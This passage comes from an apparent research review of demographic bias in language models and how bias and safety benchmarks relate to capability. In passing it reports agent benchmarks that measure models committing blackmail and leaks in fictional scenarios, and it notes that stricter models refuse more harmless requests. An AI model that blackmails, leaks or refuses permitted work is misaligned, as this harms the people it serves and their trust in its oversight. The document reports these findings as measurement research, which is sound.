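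Taraghi and colleagues also correlated the changes with each other. Versions that became more helpful in conversation also tended to become safer and less biased on clear questions. Bias on ambiguous questions had no significant relation to helpfulness or safety overall, but as models became safer and more helpful, it tended to rise within Gemma and fall within Mistral. A developer therefore could not have predicted the change in bias on ambiguous questions from the improvement in general quality. The 235 versions come from only four original models, so they amount to far fewer than 235 independent observations.

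The default-answer problem also affects BBQ. A model that always chose "unknown" would get every ambiguous question right and every clear one wrong. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen had the highest accuracy on ambiguous questions (95%) and the lowest on clear ones (80%).

### Turning reasoning on

Users can often switch a model's reasoning off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three open models of 32 billion parameters. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would default on a credit card. Each task used up to 5,000 records, each in two versions that differed only in sex or, for reoffending, in race.

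Reasoning raised the flip rate in all nine combinations of model and task. Across all pairs, it rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. Reasoning removed 620 disagreements between the two versions and created 3,508 new ones. The difference between the groups' overall rates of "yes" rose in four combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one. For QwQ's income predictions, the flip rate rose from 3.2% to 9.0% while the group difference fell from 2.1 points to 0.4.

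To see how disagreements arise, Pan and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning into ten pieces and forced the model to answer after each one. In the pairs where reasoning created a disagreement, the model usually kept its original answer for one version and gradually moved to the opposite answer for the other. The average difference in the probability of "yes" grew from 2 percentage points before reasoning to 84 at the end. A model that becomes more certain can still be biased if it becomes certain of different answers for the two people.

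Some of the increase in the flip rate reflects a change in how often the model predicted "yes" rather than greater bias. Without reasoning, QwQ predicted that neither version of the defendant would reoffend in 4,981 of 5,000 pairs, so very few predictions could flip. With reasoning, it predicted "yes" for about half of the defendants. But this does not explain the increase in Qwen3's income predictions, where the share of "yes" answers was similar with and without reasoning but the flip rate rose from 2.1% to 7.9%.

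Pan and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable word, so random word choice cannot explain the new flips. They did not test a harmless rewording, so the flips may partly be due to any small edit being able to change a long chain of reasoning. The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias. Among the new flips on reoffending, QwQ predicted a new offence only for the non-White version 269 times and only for the White version 82 times. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the figures were 116 and 63. For Qwen3 they were 174 and 170, which suggests that its answers were unstable but did not favour either group. The study does not report accuracy, so it cannot show whether reasoning improved predictions while reducing fairness.

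Reasoning had no comparable effect in pain treatment. Young and Matthews ran several models with reasoning on and off, or at high and low effort. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain in the Q-Pain cases almost 0.4 points higher on the ten-point scale and offered opioids about 10 percentage points less often, for all patients alike. When the prompt stated the patient's race, the model's average pain rating was 0.15 points higher for Black men than for White men, both with and without reasoning.

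Only one demographic difference changed significantly. When patients were identified by names instead of labels, DeepSeek's rating for Black men relative to White men fell by 0.2 points with reasoning on. The ratings for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women relative to White men also fell, which can happen when the answers for White men, the shared comparison group, shift. Across all the models, changing the patient's identity altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same prompt did.

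Moral judgments gave a more favourable result. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five models scenarios in sets of three demographic variants and counted the sets in which at least one verdict differed. With reasoning, the share fell from 30% to 10% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 20% to 10% in GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at 10% in Claude and Gemini. All the figures are multiples of ten, which suggests there were about ten sets, so GPT-5.5's improvement may rest on one set. The scenarios also have no answer key, so accuracy can't be measured on them.

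On BBQ, which has an answer key, reasoning can improve both accuracy and bias scores. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), a small distilled DeepSeek model answered 84.3% of ambiguous questions correctly with reasoning and 26.1% without, and its bias scores were 6.6 and 13.1 respectively. However, the two scores are closely tied because the standard BBQ formula calculates bias on ambiguous questions by multiplying the error rate by the lean towards the stereotype among answers that name a person. Dividing the bias score by the error rate gives a lean of roughly 42% with reasoning and 18% without. With reasoning, the model named a person much less often, but chose the stereotyped person more consistently when it named someone.

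*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) also used BBQ, and compared two DeepSeek-R1 models with counterparts trained to follow instructions but not to reason. Pan and colleagues report that it found reasoning amplified bias, and they attribute the conflict between such studies to different measures and tasks. Their explanation fits these results, since reasoning improved consistency on moral scenarios, reduced it on income and credit, and left pain ratings about as even as before.

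### Which patients a model imagines

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the race and gender of patients invented by two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with published figures for the United States. Each model received ten prompts for each of 18 medical conditions, and each prompt was repeated 100 times, giving 36,000 descriptions across the two models. For example, if 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black and the true share was 40%, the error would be 20 percentage points.

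For race, o3-mini was off by more than 20 points for at least one group in 14 of the 18 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4 in an earlier study. Both newer models typically over-represented Black patients by more than GPT-4 did, o3-mini by 44 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The results for gender were similar to GPT-4's, with errors of more than 20 points in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 each for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.

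These numbers measure the demographics of the patients a model invents, not how it would treat real patients. A model could give almost every invented sarcoidosis patient the same race and still diagnose the disease correctly in patients of any race. The model also invents one patient at a time in this test, so varied answers are rewarded more than knowledge. Suppose 60% of people with a disease are women. A model that has learned this and describes the most typical patient every time will invent only women, an error of 40 points. Docking and colleagues recognise this possibility, and in a sample of 20 descriptions they found DeepSeek-R1 reasoning that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group before choosing the patient.

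The stereotypes could still do harm, for example if a medical school used the invented cases for teaching. But the study cannot show that reasoning made them worse, because the two models are not versions of GPT-4 with reasoning added, and the GPT-4 figures come from older published data, not from a new run with the same prompts.

### Instructions, examples and missing details

Prompts are easier to change than models. Wang and colleagues found, using posts about stress, that asking GPT-4 to check its answers for bias can reduce the disparity between groups without lowering F1. This instruction leaves the demographic details in the prompt, so its effect depends on the model following it.

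The right instruction also depends on the task. A model that sorts otherwise identical chest-pain patients should ignore their race. For models that invent patients, Docking and colleagues propose an instruction to match the real demographic distribution of a disease, but they did not test it.

A prompt can also include worked examples. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, varied how they chose these examples, such as by picking ones similar to the question or balancing them across groups. The models had to identify the occupation in a biography, the sentiment of a tweet, or whether a post was toxic. No selection method consistently improved fairness, and overall performance did not indicate which models were fair. The fairest models often did worse than random guessing. One of them had an F1 about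 25 points below that of a small classifier trained with a fairness objective, and it performed similarly across groups only because it did badly on all of them.

Removing the demographic detail seems safer than asking a model to ignore it. If nothing else in the text reveals the person's group, the two versions of a counterfactual test become identical, and only noise can change the prediction. Gaps between real groups can still remain. Zhou and colleagues ran their hospital tasks with and without an explicit statement of the patient's demographics, so their results show the effect of leaving it out. The gap is again the difference between the shares of Black and White patients with a favourable prediction.

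| Task and model | Accuracy, stated → left out | Racial gap, stated → left out |
|---|---|---|
| Death, GPT-4 | 79% → 77% | 7.4 → 8.2 |
| Death, Claude-3 | 51% → 73% | 6.4 → 11.5 |
| Death, LLaMA-3 | 72% → 73% | 17.6 → 8.3 |
| Readmission, GPT-4 | 57% → 55% | 7.1 → 10.5 |
| Readmission, Claude-3 | 58% → 53% | 12.2 → 7.9 |
| Readmission, LLaMA-3 | 55% → 53% | 26.7 → 9.3 |

Leaving the statement out greatly reduced LLaMA-3's gaps with little or no loss of accuracy, but it slightly widened GPT-4's. In all six cases, a gap of at least 7 points remained. The rest of the record may still reveal a patient's group or differ between groups for other reasons.

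Racial cues are especially hard to remove from conversations. GPT-4 guessed the participant's race correctly from wording alone in 75% of the neighbour conversations and 79% of the landlord conversations, where chance would give 50%. LLaMA-3 was right about 60% of the time. In explaining one guess, it linked frustration about a leaking flat to African American culture. Claude-3 refused to guess, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it may still be able to infer race and that the cues may still influence its diagnosis.

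Removing demographic details also removes information that doctors need, such as age. In a hypothetical case, two patients have the same hospital note, but one is 60 with a 5% risk of dying within a year and the other is 95 with a 30% risk. If the prompt hides their ages and such patients are equally common, the best possible estimate is 17.5% for both. The demographic shift is zero, but the model overstates the younger patient's risk and understates the older one's. None of the experiments here measures this loss directly. Adappanavar and colleagues kept each patient's age in every version and removed conditions specific to one sex, so their neutral prompts avoid the problem.

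### Changes in accuracy and fairness compared

The table covers only experiments that changed one model or its prompt.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning four models on triage and opioid decisions | Up 11 to 35 points in all eight cases | mFARM score up in four, down in three, level in one |
| Fine-tuning LLaMA-3 to predict deaths | 73% → 68% | Racial gap in favourable predictions up from 8 to 14 points |
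| Fine-tuning LLaMA-3 on exam questions | 59% → 71% | Gap between ethnic groups up from 14 to 34 points |
| Giving GPT-4 web search on exam questions | 69% → 87% | Gap between ethnic groups down from 24 to 2 points |
| Fine-tuning four models on ordinary conversation | BBQ accuracy down overall | More bias on clear questions |
| Reasoning on income, reoffending and credit | Not reported | Flip rate up from 1.7% to 8.6%, group difference mixed |
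| Reasoning on pain treatment | No suitable answer key | Little reliable change |
| Reasoning on moral scenarios | No answer key | More consistent in three models, level in two |
| Reasoning on ambiguous BBQ questions | 26% → 84% | Bias score down from 13.1 to 6.6 |
| Asking GPT-4 to check for bias on stress posts | F1 78.1% → 78.7% | Disparity down from 38.2% to 31.6% |
| Leaving out stated demographics on two hospital tasks | Up in two cases, down in four | Racial gap smaller in three cases, larger in three |

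## Correlations between capability and safety benchmarks

Experiments that change one model each cover only a few models, while a buyer may have to choose among dozens. Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models to find which safety scores simply rise with general ability. They call presenting such a rise as progress on safety "safetywashing". Their method also indicates how well a capability score could replace a bias test.

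### One capability score for each model

The method has four steps:

1. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test. The tests include general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics and MedQA, the medical exam dataset behind many of the clinical experiments.
2. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that easy and hard tests were on the same scale.
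3. They calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the columns that varies most from model to model. Its value for each model is that model's capability score.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

If there were only two tests and their scores rose together, the third step would weight them equally:

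capability score = (first rescaled score + second rescaled score) ÷ √2

A model one standard deviation above average on MedQA and two above average on MMLU would score 3 ÷ 1.41 = 2.1.

Across all 12 tests, the first component captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. MedQA had the highest rank correlation with the capability score, at 90% (Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so this is a rho of 0.90). The correlation is high partly because MedQA contributes to the score, but so do the other 11 tests. When models differ this much in ability, a medical exam evidently ranks them much as a general test would. A bias test's correlation with the capability score is therefore a reasonable guide to how well medical exam scores would predict scores on that bias test.

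### The bias results from 2024

Ren and colleagues also ran the analysis on 27 base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. A positive figure in this table means more capable models looked fairer.

| Test | What the model has to do | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, clear questions | Find the answer in a short text | 77% | 84% |
| Winogender | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 76% | 86% |
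| Discrim-Eval | Decide on loans, transplants and scholarships | 33% | 14% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Compare stereotyped sentences with alternatives | 29% | −32% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Recognise that the text gives no answer | −37% | 31% |

Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that bias benchmarks are mostly distinct from capability, except for Winogender and the clear BBQ questions.

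With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 39% in either direction to be significant, and the three low correlations for chat models all fall short. These estimates are imprecise, though. The −37% result is compatible with a true correlation from about −67% to 3%, so more capable chat models could have been considerably worse on ambiguous questions or no different.

The correlations for CrowS-Pairs and the ambiguous BBQ questions also have opposite signs in base and chat models. Assistant training may therefore affect whether capability correlates with fairness, although none of these four correlations is significant.

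The Discrim-Eval figure combines several groups because Ren and colleagues used each model's largest gap. Separate correlations for the chat models range from 34% for non-binary people compared with men to −43% for people under 60 compared with 60-year-olds, so more capable models tended to be fairer on one comparison and less fair on another. Only the age correlation is statistically significant, and with six comparisons, one such result would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

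### Why the two halves of BBQ differ

In one BBQ question, two men arrive at a lawyer's office, one carrying a new briefcase and the other using a wheelchair. The model has to identify which of them could not understand the discussion. Only the clear version would include enough information to answer, such as that the man with the briefcase kept asking what the lawyer meant.

The clear version mainly tests reading comprehension. A weak model may miss the added sentence or confuse the two men, and so lose points without any prejudice against wheelchair users. Scores rise as models' reading comprehension improves.

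The text of the ambiguous version doesn't contain the answer, so a model can't find it by reading better. A model that chose at random would get a third of these questions right and would not favour the stereotyped answer. A more capable model might answer that there isn't enough information, or it might rely on a learned association and name the man in the wheelchair. Greater capability could therefore raise or lower the score, which may be why the correlation is weak.

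Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast in tests of ethics. The correlation with capability was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, but −67% for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer. A model can evidently become better at identifying right conduct while behaving worse. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation each time.

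Capability has a 77% correlation with how models rank on BBQ's clear questions, so it accounts for about 59% of the variation in those rankings. A good score on these questions therefore mostly shows that a model reads well. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting these scores as a safety metric, although BBQ includes the clear questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

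Capability accounts for only about 11% of the variation in Discrim-Eval results. A hospital or court that cares about the decisions in Discrim-Eval has to test them directly, because a capability score would barely help predict the result. But a low correlation doesn't show that a bias test is good, since a test that produced pure noise would also have a correlation with capability close to zero. One way to distinguish a good test from a noisy one is to check whether its results are consistent with those of other bias tests.

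### Do bias tests agree with each other?

In social science, a test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Two tests of the same property should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and their rankings should agree more than those from tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

Desai, Truong and colleagues applied these two checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). The paper is the closest thing to a repeat of Ren and colleagues' analysis on newer models. Its models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V4-flash, but not the strongest models of late 2026. Its capability tests include MedQA, questions from the US law school admission test and a test of legal reasoning. Desai and colleagues excluded eight benchmarks that could not rank models reliably and analysed the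 other 48.

The capability tests were positively correlated with each other, and knowledge tests correlated with reasoning tests about as strongly as with other knowledge tests. Correlations between the bias tests were often close to zero or negative. For instance, a model's rank on BBQ questions about gender predicted its rank on BBQ questions about race better than it predicted its rank on other tests of gender bias. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one gender-bias test will do well on another.

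Desai and colleagues then asked whether BBQ accuracy, averaged over the clear and ambiguous halves, behaves more like a bias test or a reasoning test. They compared the average size of its correlations with each kind, ignoring the sign:

difference = average |rho| with reasoning tests − average |rho| with other bias tests

The two averages differed by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test does. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

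Some of this link may come from the question format. BBQ is multiple-choice, like several of the reasoning tests, and Desai and colleagues found elsewhere in their data that a shared format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared subject did. They also did not control for general ability, which could on its own make BBQ accuracy track reasoning.

In another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, models with more knowledge tended to score worse on fairness. The model reads a list of personal details, including race, gender, age and education, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its fairness score is lower when the share of "yes" answers differs more between groups. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about real inequalities may predict high incomes less often for disadvantaged groups, and so score worse. This explanation matches the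 second hypothesis, that capable models learn the inequalities in their training text. A clinical or legal test could produce the same pattern if it scored fairness this way and real outcomes differed between groups.

Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed the 27 older and 26 newer models separately, so the findings do not depend on one generation of models. However, two details of their procedure could have affected the bias results. They limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (words or parts of words), which left most models no room to reason in writing, and such reasoning can greatly change accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions. In their tests of difference awareness, they also told the models that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic, even though the correct answer to many of those questions depends on one.

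A correlation between total scores can also overstate what two tests have in common. Models' scores on CALM, a bias test, had a correlation of 0.57 with their scores on a test of whether they can tell if two database entries describe the same thing. But when Desai and colleagues predicted the models' answers to individual questions, their predictions were clearly better if they assumed a separate ability for each test than if they assumed a shared one.

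### Recognising when groups differ

A model can do well on ambiguous BBQ questions by always refusing to choose between two people. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the DiffAware and CtxtAware scores, wrote questions where this strategy fails. In their version of the lawyer's-office question, the model must say which man it would be more harmful to assume could not follow the discussion. The correct answer is the man in the wheelchair, because that assumption matches a stereotype. This answer rests on a value judgment.

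Four of their eight tests depend on such values and the other four on facts, including American discrimination law and which religious groups could argue for asylum. Each test has 2,000 questions, but many are rewordings of a smaller set of scenarios. The legal test, for instance, uses 66 scenarios in which groups differ.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and compared the results with MMLU scores, which they used to measure capability. CtxtAware rose with capability, but DiffAware did not correlate with it. They suggest that DiffAware depends more on how a company trains a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably than on how much the model knows.

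The formulas offer another possible reason. DiffAware counts only how many real differences a model recognises, while CtxtAware also penalises distinctions it should not make. Suppose there are 100 questions where groups differ and 100 where they do not:

| Invented model | Correct differences found | Wrongful distinctions | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 2 | 0.20 | 20 ÷ 22 = 0.91 |
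| Bold | 80 | 40 | 0.80 | 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67 |

The cautious model has the better CtxtAware score despite missing four out of five real differences. If more capable models are also more cautious about singling out groups, CtxtAware could rise with capability while DiffAware stayed level or fell. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between capability and DiffAware, even though none was found.

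Good results on the usual bias tests did not carry over to the new tests either. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of a perfect 1 on BBQ and Discrim-Eval, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests.

Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instruction made models more willing to accept one group's claim instead of rejecting both. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences could raise DiffAware, but they lowered CtxtAware.

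These tests do not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so they can't show whether a model with a high exam score would recognise those reasons.

### How unstable these correlations are

Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, shows how much a correlation can depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit by Wang, Han and colleagues (July 2026), ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of agents' work from unsafe ones. Another, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task a model completes.

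Over the first seven models, the correlation between recognising safe records and avoiding harmful tasks was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Over 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, close to the 27% expected if the two scores were unrelated. Even with the full set, leaving out one developer's models could shift the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39.

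A significant correlation can also disappear when more models are tested. Over the first nine models, MMLU had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, above the 0.70 needed for significance. Over 20 models, the correlation was only 0.16. HALF's strongest correlations come from just eight models, so they could shrink too.

The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of models. Using the same R-Judge answers from the same 20 models, MMLU had a correlation of 0.76 with the F1 score for unsafe records but 0.16 with the recognition of safe ones. A model that labelled every record "unsafe" would also get a respectable F1. If π is the share of records that really are unsafe, here 52.7%, then:

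F1 for always answering "unsafe" = 2π ÷ (1 + π) = 1.054 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The audit also compared a knowledge score, the average of MMLU and a graduate-level science test, with how the models behaved as agents. More knowledgeable models tended to do better on customer-service tasks (correlation +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). In an expanded panel of 40 models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16. That change is within the range of chance, so the data don't settle whether knowledge makes blackmail and leaks more likely.

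A model's developer was more informative than its knowledge. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang, Han and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half in refusing harmful requests. They do not treat this as proof of cause, because each company contributed only a few models, but it fits the idea that a company's safety training matters more than its models' knowledge.

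*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures harmful tendencies in AI agents, also found little relation between safety and capability. Safety had a correlation of about 0.10 with a widely used score for general ability, which is based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

Safety may also have too many separate parts for one number to represent. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for common factors behind eight safety benchmarks, using complete results from 134 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), and stricter models tended to refuse more harmless requests. None of the eight benchmarks measures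 demographic bias, so fairness could be another factor.

### Between a score and a claim about safety

Even a bias test that is independent of capability may measure something narrower than its name suggests. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know, usually with prepared prompts. Bias tests that insert different groups into a fixed template are typical. Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they do not cover.

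The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks mainly report the share of answers that pass or fail, which treats every failure as equally serious. A flip rate has the same weakness, because it counts a changed recommendation for acne cream the same as a changed decision about chest pain. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

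A pass rate also ignores how often a situation arises in practice. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests:

estimated frequency in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. By the formula, the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 91,000 total requests, and a sexual one about once in 111. Their table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match the formula. The estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, compared with about seven for the failure rates in the test.

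The same correction would change how a hospital interprets a fairness test. Suppose a model's advice changes with the patient's sex in 10% of cases of a rare disease that affects one patient in 1,000, and in 2% of cases of a complaint that affects one in ten. Among 10,000 patients, the advice would change for one patient with the rare disease and 20 with the common complaint.

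## Evidence from real use, company reports and regulation

A benchmark usually gives the model a complete description of a case, written by an expert. In practice, patients and clients decide what to tell the model and whether to follow its answer, and either choice can reduce accuracy. People also differ in how they write and what they trust, so a model that treats demographic groups equally on test cases may still produce unequal results among real users.

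### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this loss of accuracy in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

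Participants imagined being the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three randomly assigned groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
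|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

Participants with a model chose the best response about as often as the control group did, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least another 34 points less often. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested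 an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones.

The models' ranking also changed. Command R+ was the least likely of the three to name a relevant condition when it worked alone (90.8%) and the most likely to mention one in conversation (73.2%), but its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. The differences between the models' users are small enough to be due to chance, but a buyer could not have identified the best model for the public from the models' own performance alone.

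Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well users did. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Patients simulated by another language model were also a poor substitute for real users. On scenarios where simulated patients using GPT-4o scored ten points higher, real users scored only about three points higher at choosing a response. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' scores and the real users' scores.

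The models date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

### What the experiment can show about fairness

The study tests whether a model's own accuracy can stand in for the accuracy of people who use it. It does not test demographic fairness. The main results combine all participants, and only the supplement breaks them down by sex.

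The design would still suit a fairness test well. Participants received their scenarios at random, unlike people in real court cases or medical records, so women and men, or fluent and less fluent English speakers, faced the same mix of illnesses. Any gap between groups would come from what they wrote, how the model replied or what they did with the reply.

Such a gap can arise even if a model passes every counterfactual test. In a hypothetical example, a model always names the right condition when it has enough information, whoever the patient is, so its flip rate on complete descriptions is zero. Confident writers supply enough information in 80% of conversations and less confident writers in 60%, and both groups accept a correct suggestion half the time. Confident writers therefore end up with the right condition in 40% of conversations, and less confident writers in 30%.

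Small differences in wording can also greatly change a model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. One pair of messages is not evidence of bias, but a group could receive the worse advice more often because of how its members usually phrase their messages.

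The experiment is too small to detect moderate gaps reliably. If women and men each gave 300 of the 600 answers for one model, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points in how often they named a relevant condition. For a minority that gave a tenth of the answers, the difference would have to be about 18 points to have the same chance of being detected. To establish that a chatbot serves such a group equally well, a researcher would need to recruit many more of its members than a representative sample contains.

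### The tone of advice

Whether people follow correct advice may depend on how confident it sounds. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". If a model sounded more confident with some groups than with others, those groups might act differently on the same advice.

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences of this kind, without real users, in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each one, in eight combinations of age, gender and place of birth. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered every request.

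The researchers then counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" and used a program to rate how positive each answer sounded. GPT-4 hedged more in answers to younger US-born men than in answers to older US-born women (0.73 against 0.40, p = 0.012). Llama 3.1 sounded less positive in answers to older immigrant women than in answers to younger immigrant men (0.55 against 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.047).

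Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every average it lists is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so the averages seem to be hedging words per answer. The difference in GPT-4's hedging would then be ten words in total across thirty answers of about 150 words each.

The researchers also compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models, for a total of 224 comparisons. About 11 of these would fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this. They ran each prompt once and did not test a rewording that kept the same meaning, so some of the differences may be noise.

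Career advice also has no set of correct answers to score against, so the audit can't show whether the more accurate model was fairer. Its method would be more informative in medicine, where a researcher could check whether the model recommended emergency care and how firmly.

### What companies publish about their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. A hospital or law firm deciding whether to buy access to a new model may have little other evidence about it.

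Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model under two names. Mythos has fewer restrictions. The card reports scores on two health benchmarks. In HealthBench, a grading model marks 5,000 conversations with patients against criteria written by experts. HealthBench Professional uses 525 conversations written by physicians, including consultations and documentation.

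For demographic bias, Anthropic uses BBQ. The scores for four recent models show how little its ambiguous half can now distinguish:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional | BBQ, clear | BBQ, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 66.7% | 74.2% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1% | 73.4% | 82.1% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 61.2% | 68.9% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
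| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 62.4% | 72.4% | 98.6% |

The best three models are within a tenth of a point of each other on the ambiguous questions, so a higher HealthBench score can't predict a better result there. The models still differ on the clear questions, but their ranking doesn't match their HealthBench ranking. Opus 5 ranks first on HealthBench but only third on the clear questions. Four models from one company are far too few to establish a correlation.

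The remaining errors on clear questions also differ from ordinary prejudice. Mythos 5.1 is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. Anthropic puts this lean at −0.91%, where zero means no lean. In a clinic, a model that hesitated to state a well-supported conclusion because it matched a stereotype about the patient could delay treatment, even though the same caution looks harmless in a BBQ question.

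Anthropic ran the health tests with reasoning at maximum effort, but ran the BBQ bias test with reasoning switched off in every model that allows this. Reasoning can raise or lower measured bias, so the bias score may not hold at the setting used for the health tests. A hospital would normally use only one of these settings.

The card's legal test, Legal Agent Benchmark, has even less to do with fairness. The model prepares documents that a law firm partner might request from a junior colleague, and the test doesn't measure how it would judge a defendant or an asylum claim. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the marking criteria on average, but all of them in only 19.1% of tasks.

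Anthropic also tests replies to people who mention suicide or self-harm. On single messages that posed a potential risk, 99.3% of Fable 5.1's replies were harmless. In longer conversations, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately only 60% of the time (margin of error 14 points) when it had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's messages. In Anthropic's own app, which has a system prompt, it responded appropriately 94% of the time.

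A company that builds a counselling service on the model would therefore have to test its own version. It could not rely on the near-perfect score for single messages or on the result for an app whose instructions it does not use. Anthropic advises such developers to add similar safeguards.

None of the card's health, legal or mental-health tests is counterfactual. Anthropic does use paired prompts to measure political even-handedness. It writes 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides, and a grading model checks whether Claude engages with both equally well. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%. The same method could compare advice to a male and a female patient, so technical difficulty does not explain the lack of a medical version.

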